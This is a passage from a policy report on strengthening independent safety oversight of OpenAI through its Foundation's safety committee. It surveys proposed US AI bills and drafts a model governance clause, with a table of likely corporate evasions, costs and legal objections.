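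The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, which could make the verifier lenient. The bill is meant to offset this by putting the verifier's license at risk if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is a good incentive because losing the license would hurt the verifier far more than losing one client.

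In September, Senator Adam Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said he wanted the law to require them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the monitoring. Its sponsors describe it as a minimum standard that states may build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

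The White House has acted faster than Congress but less forcefully. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI and other companies promised more internal oversight and independent audits under a nonbinding framework. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies would have to make their commitments more specific. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SI Force, a White House body, has since told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

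A small amendment to any of these federal schemes could require that inspectors', verifiers' or auditors' reports on a developer also go to the safety committee of the charity that controls it. This would cost almost nothing, and the committee would learn of problems from someone other than management.

### A model clause

The clause below is this report's own draft. It takes the funding rule from Sarbanes-Oxley, direct access from the bank standards, and payment by the company from Horwitz. "The Committee" means the members of the SSC who are not on the company's board, currently Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. The attached list of events would be the one proposed earlier for incident notices.

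1. The Committee hires, pays and dismisses its own staff. They may not own shares in the Company or work for it within a year of leaving.
2. Each January the Company pays the Committee at least $21 million, adjusted for inflation, and more if the Committee reasonably needs it. The Committee decides how to spend the money and publishes audited accounts.
3. The Committee and its staff may inspect any record, system or model and speak privately with any employee, within two working days of asking or within 24 hours during an incident. The Company keeps logs and incident records for at least three years.
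4. The Company notifies every member of the Committee within 24 hours after any employee confirms an event on the attached list, or sooner if the list says so.
5. The Committee chooses its own lawyers, who may not also work for the Company.
6. Each year the Committee publishes the size of its staff, the number of incidents reported to it, and every request that the Company refused or answered late.
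7. If the Company breaks these terms, the Committee may halt any release or test that it cannot properly review as a result. The Committee or either attorney general may ask a court to enforce the terms at the Company's expense.
8. The Foundation gives both attorneys general 21 days' notice before removing a member of the Committee. Changes to this clause require their consent and the Committee's.

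For each of the first seven items, the table lists how the company might evade it, what it would cost and what objections a lawyer might raise.

| Item | Likely evasion | Main cost | Legal objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The full board appoints members who will not use their powers | Fewer eligible candidates | Directors cannot give up their duty to supervise the charity |
| Budget | The company pays the minimum and disputes anything more | $21 million a year | The company gets too little in return |
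| Access | Managers label records as legal advice, or stop writing things down | Engineers' time and some risk of leaks | Sharing legal advice can end its confidentiality |
| Incident notice | Staff put off "confirming" an event | A few hours a month | After a listing, a notice may contain inside information |
| Lawyers | The company offers the firm work later | Legal fees | None of much weight |
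| Public report | The committee writes vaguely | Staff time and possible embarrassment | Publication could reveal secrets or hurt OpenAI in court |
| Remedy | The company denies any breach | Delayed releases | The company's board loses too much authority |

The budget is the easiest item to defend. It would cost about 0.04 percent of the company's annual revenue, and the company benefits if the committee catches a dangerous fault before customers or courts do. The committee's right to ask for more should keep the minimum from becoming a maximum, and the published accounts would show whether the committee was running short of money.

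Access would cause more disputes. If the company showed its lawyers' advice to a committee of another corporation, it might lose the right to keep that advice secret in a lawsuit. The two corporations could sign an agreement to protect advice on matters where they share an interest, and the company could withhold advice about its disputes with the committee. It would still have to hand over facts such as test logs, even if a lawyer was copied on the email containing them.

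Records that were never made are harder to deal with than records that are withheld. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless records are made as events happen. Item 3 covers this for automatic computer logs. Private interviews are the best substitute when engineers have doubts they never write down.

An incident notice could move the share price of a listed company. Securities law allows the company to share such news with overseers who must keep it secret, but the committee's members and staff could not trade on it, and they would already be barred from owning the shares. To discourage the company from delaying confirmation of an event, the committee could check the logs afterwards and publish the longest gap between a first alert and the company's notice.

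A public report that described weak points in detail could help attackers exploit them. Under item 6, the report needs only totals and a list of refused or late requests, which the committee can describe without technical details. A vague report would reflect badly on the committee's members, who would be named as its authors.

The power to halt work is the most expensive provision, because a week's delay to a major model could cost far more than the annual budget, and rivals would keep working. The draft applies this power only to work that the breach prevents the committee from reviewing, so a late invoice would not stop a release. Without this power, the committee would have to go to court for the documents and might get them months after the release.

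Delaware amended its corporate law in 2024 to let a company agree with a stockholder to restrict its own actions or seek someone else's approval first. OpenAI Group could make such an agreement with the Foundation, which is a stockholder. If OpenAI Group's directors object that they cannot sign away decisions the law gives them, the amendment largely resolves that objection. The company's charter could repeat the agreement's main terms to remove any remaining doubt.

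The charity's full board would remain responsible for a committee whose staff it could not dismiss. Delaware law allows a certificate of incorporation to give some of a board's powers to other people, so the Foundation could put the committee's authority in its certificate. Two members with $21 million and no supervisor could also hire their friends or pursue a grudge. Audited accounts offer some protection, and the full board could still remove a member after giving notice. A board dominated by the company's directors could also use that power to remove an overseer it found troublesome, but the attorneys general would have three weeks to question the reasons for the removal.

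The clause would be most secure in a court-supervised settlement, with matching terms in both organizations' certificates. A statute would carry less risk if Delaware or Congress passed it than if California did. Under a long-standing rule, the state where a corporation is incorporated governs its internal affairs, and both of OpenAI's main organizations are Delaware corporations. California could more easily require safety reports from a company that does business there than decide who hires the staff of a Delaware charity's committee.

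### Objections to legal requirements

Many people who have worked in a regulated company expect required oversight to become paperwork, and bank regulators in the United States came to share that worry. New standards from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation direct examiners to material financial risks instead of "process and documentation concerns", according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The final rules, dated 27 August, also limit how far back examiners can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The regulators also wanted to lighten the burden on banks, so their decision doesn't prove that the paperwork was useless.

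A requirement to fund investigators is less likely to lead to box-ticking than a requirement to follow a procedure, because the investigators decide what to examine. They could still waste the money on reports nobody reads. To check, an outside team could plant an error in a safety test report once a year, without warning, and see whether the committee's staff caught it. Tests like this can reveal serious failures, as in 2015, when undercover inspectors got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

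Others would leave the work to government inspectors. An inspector can have legal power to enter a company, does not depend on it for pay, and can compare several developers. A nonprofit board can halt only its own company's model, and a rival can still release a similar one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate in September to let the government set binding standards and require independent audits, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". This argument is correct for dangers that every developer's models share, and no amount of funding for the SSC would change that.

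But inspectors can fail to follow up on warning signs. The OCC had examiners stationed at Wells Fargo, and its own 2017 review found that they had known by early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices there. They raised the complaints with an executive but did not make the bank find the cause. The AI inspectors also do not exist yet. Congress has not passed the SAFE AI Act, and Hashim and colleagues write that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

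Supporters of private verifiers doubt that government could do the job well. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* prefers licensed verifiers to government testers because "the tests don't exist yet" and a new industry might develop them faster. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, likes that licensing verifiers is more flexible than writing technical standards into law. Their argument against government testing applies equally to relying on any single checker, including a private one.

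A well-funded board committee would also have a different job from an inspector. An inspector checks whether a company has broken a rule or created a danger that the law covers, while the Foundation's directors must judge whether the company is serving its mission, and can act on concerns the law doesn't cover. They can already halt a release. If inspectors arrive later, the committee's staff would know where the records are and could tell them which of management's assurances had proved wrong.

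The remaining objection is that a state should not decide how a private charity sets up its office. Charities need freedom to disagree with officials, and attorneys general are politicians who may want concessions that have little to do with a charity's purpose. For example, California's agreement with OpenAI includes a promise to keep its headquarters in the state, which more clearly protects jobs and tax revenue than humanity from dangerous AI. An attorney general who could also choose the committee's staff could influence which models the company released.

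States already set conditions when ownership of a charity's hospital changes, and few people consider that an attack on charity. OpenAI also sought the states' consent to a restructuring that put charitable assets at stake. These precedents justify requiring a minimum level of resources, but not letting officials direct the oversight. The draft therefore lets the attorneys general enforce the clause and gives them a say in changes to it, but not in whom the committee hires, what it investigates or when it stops a model.
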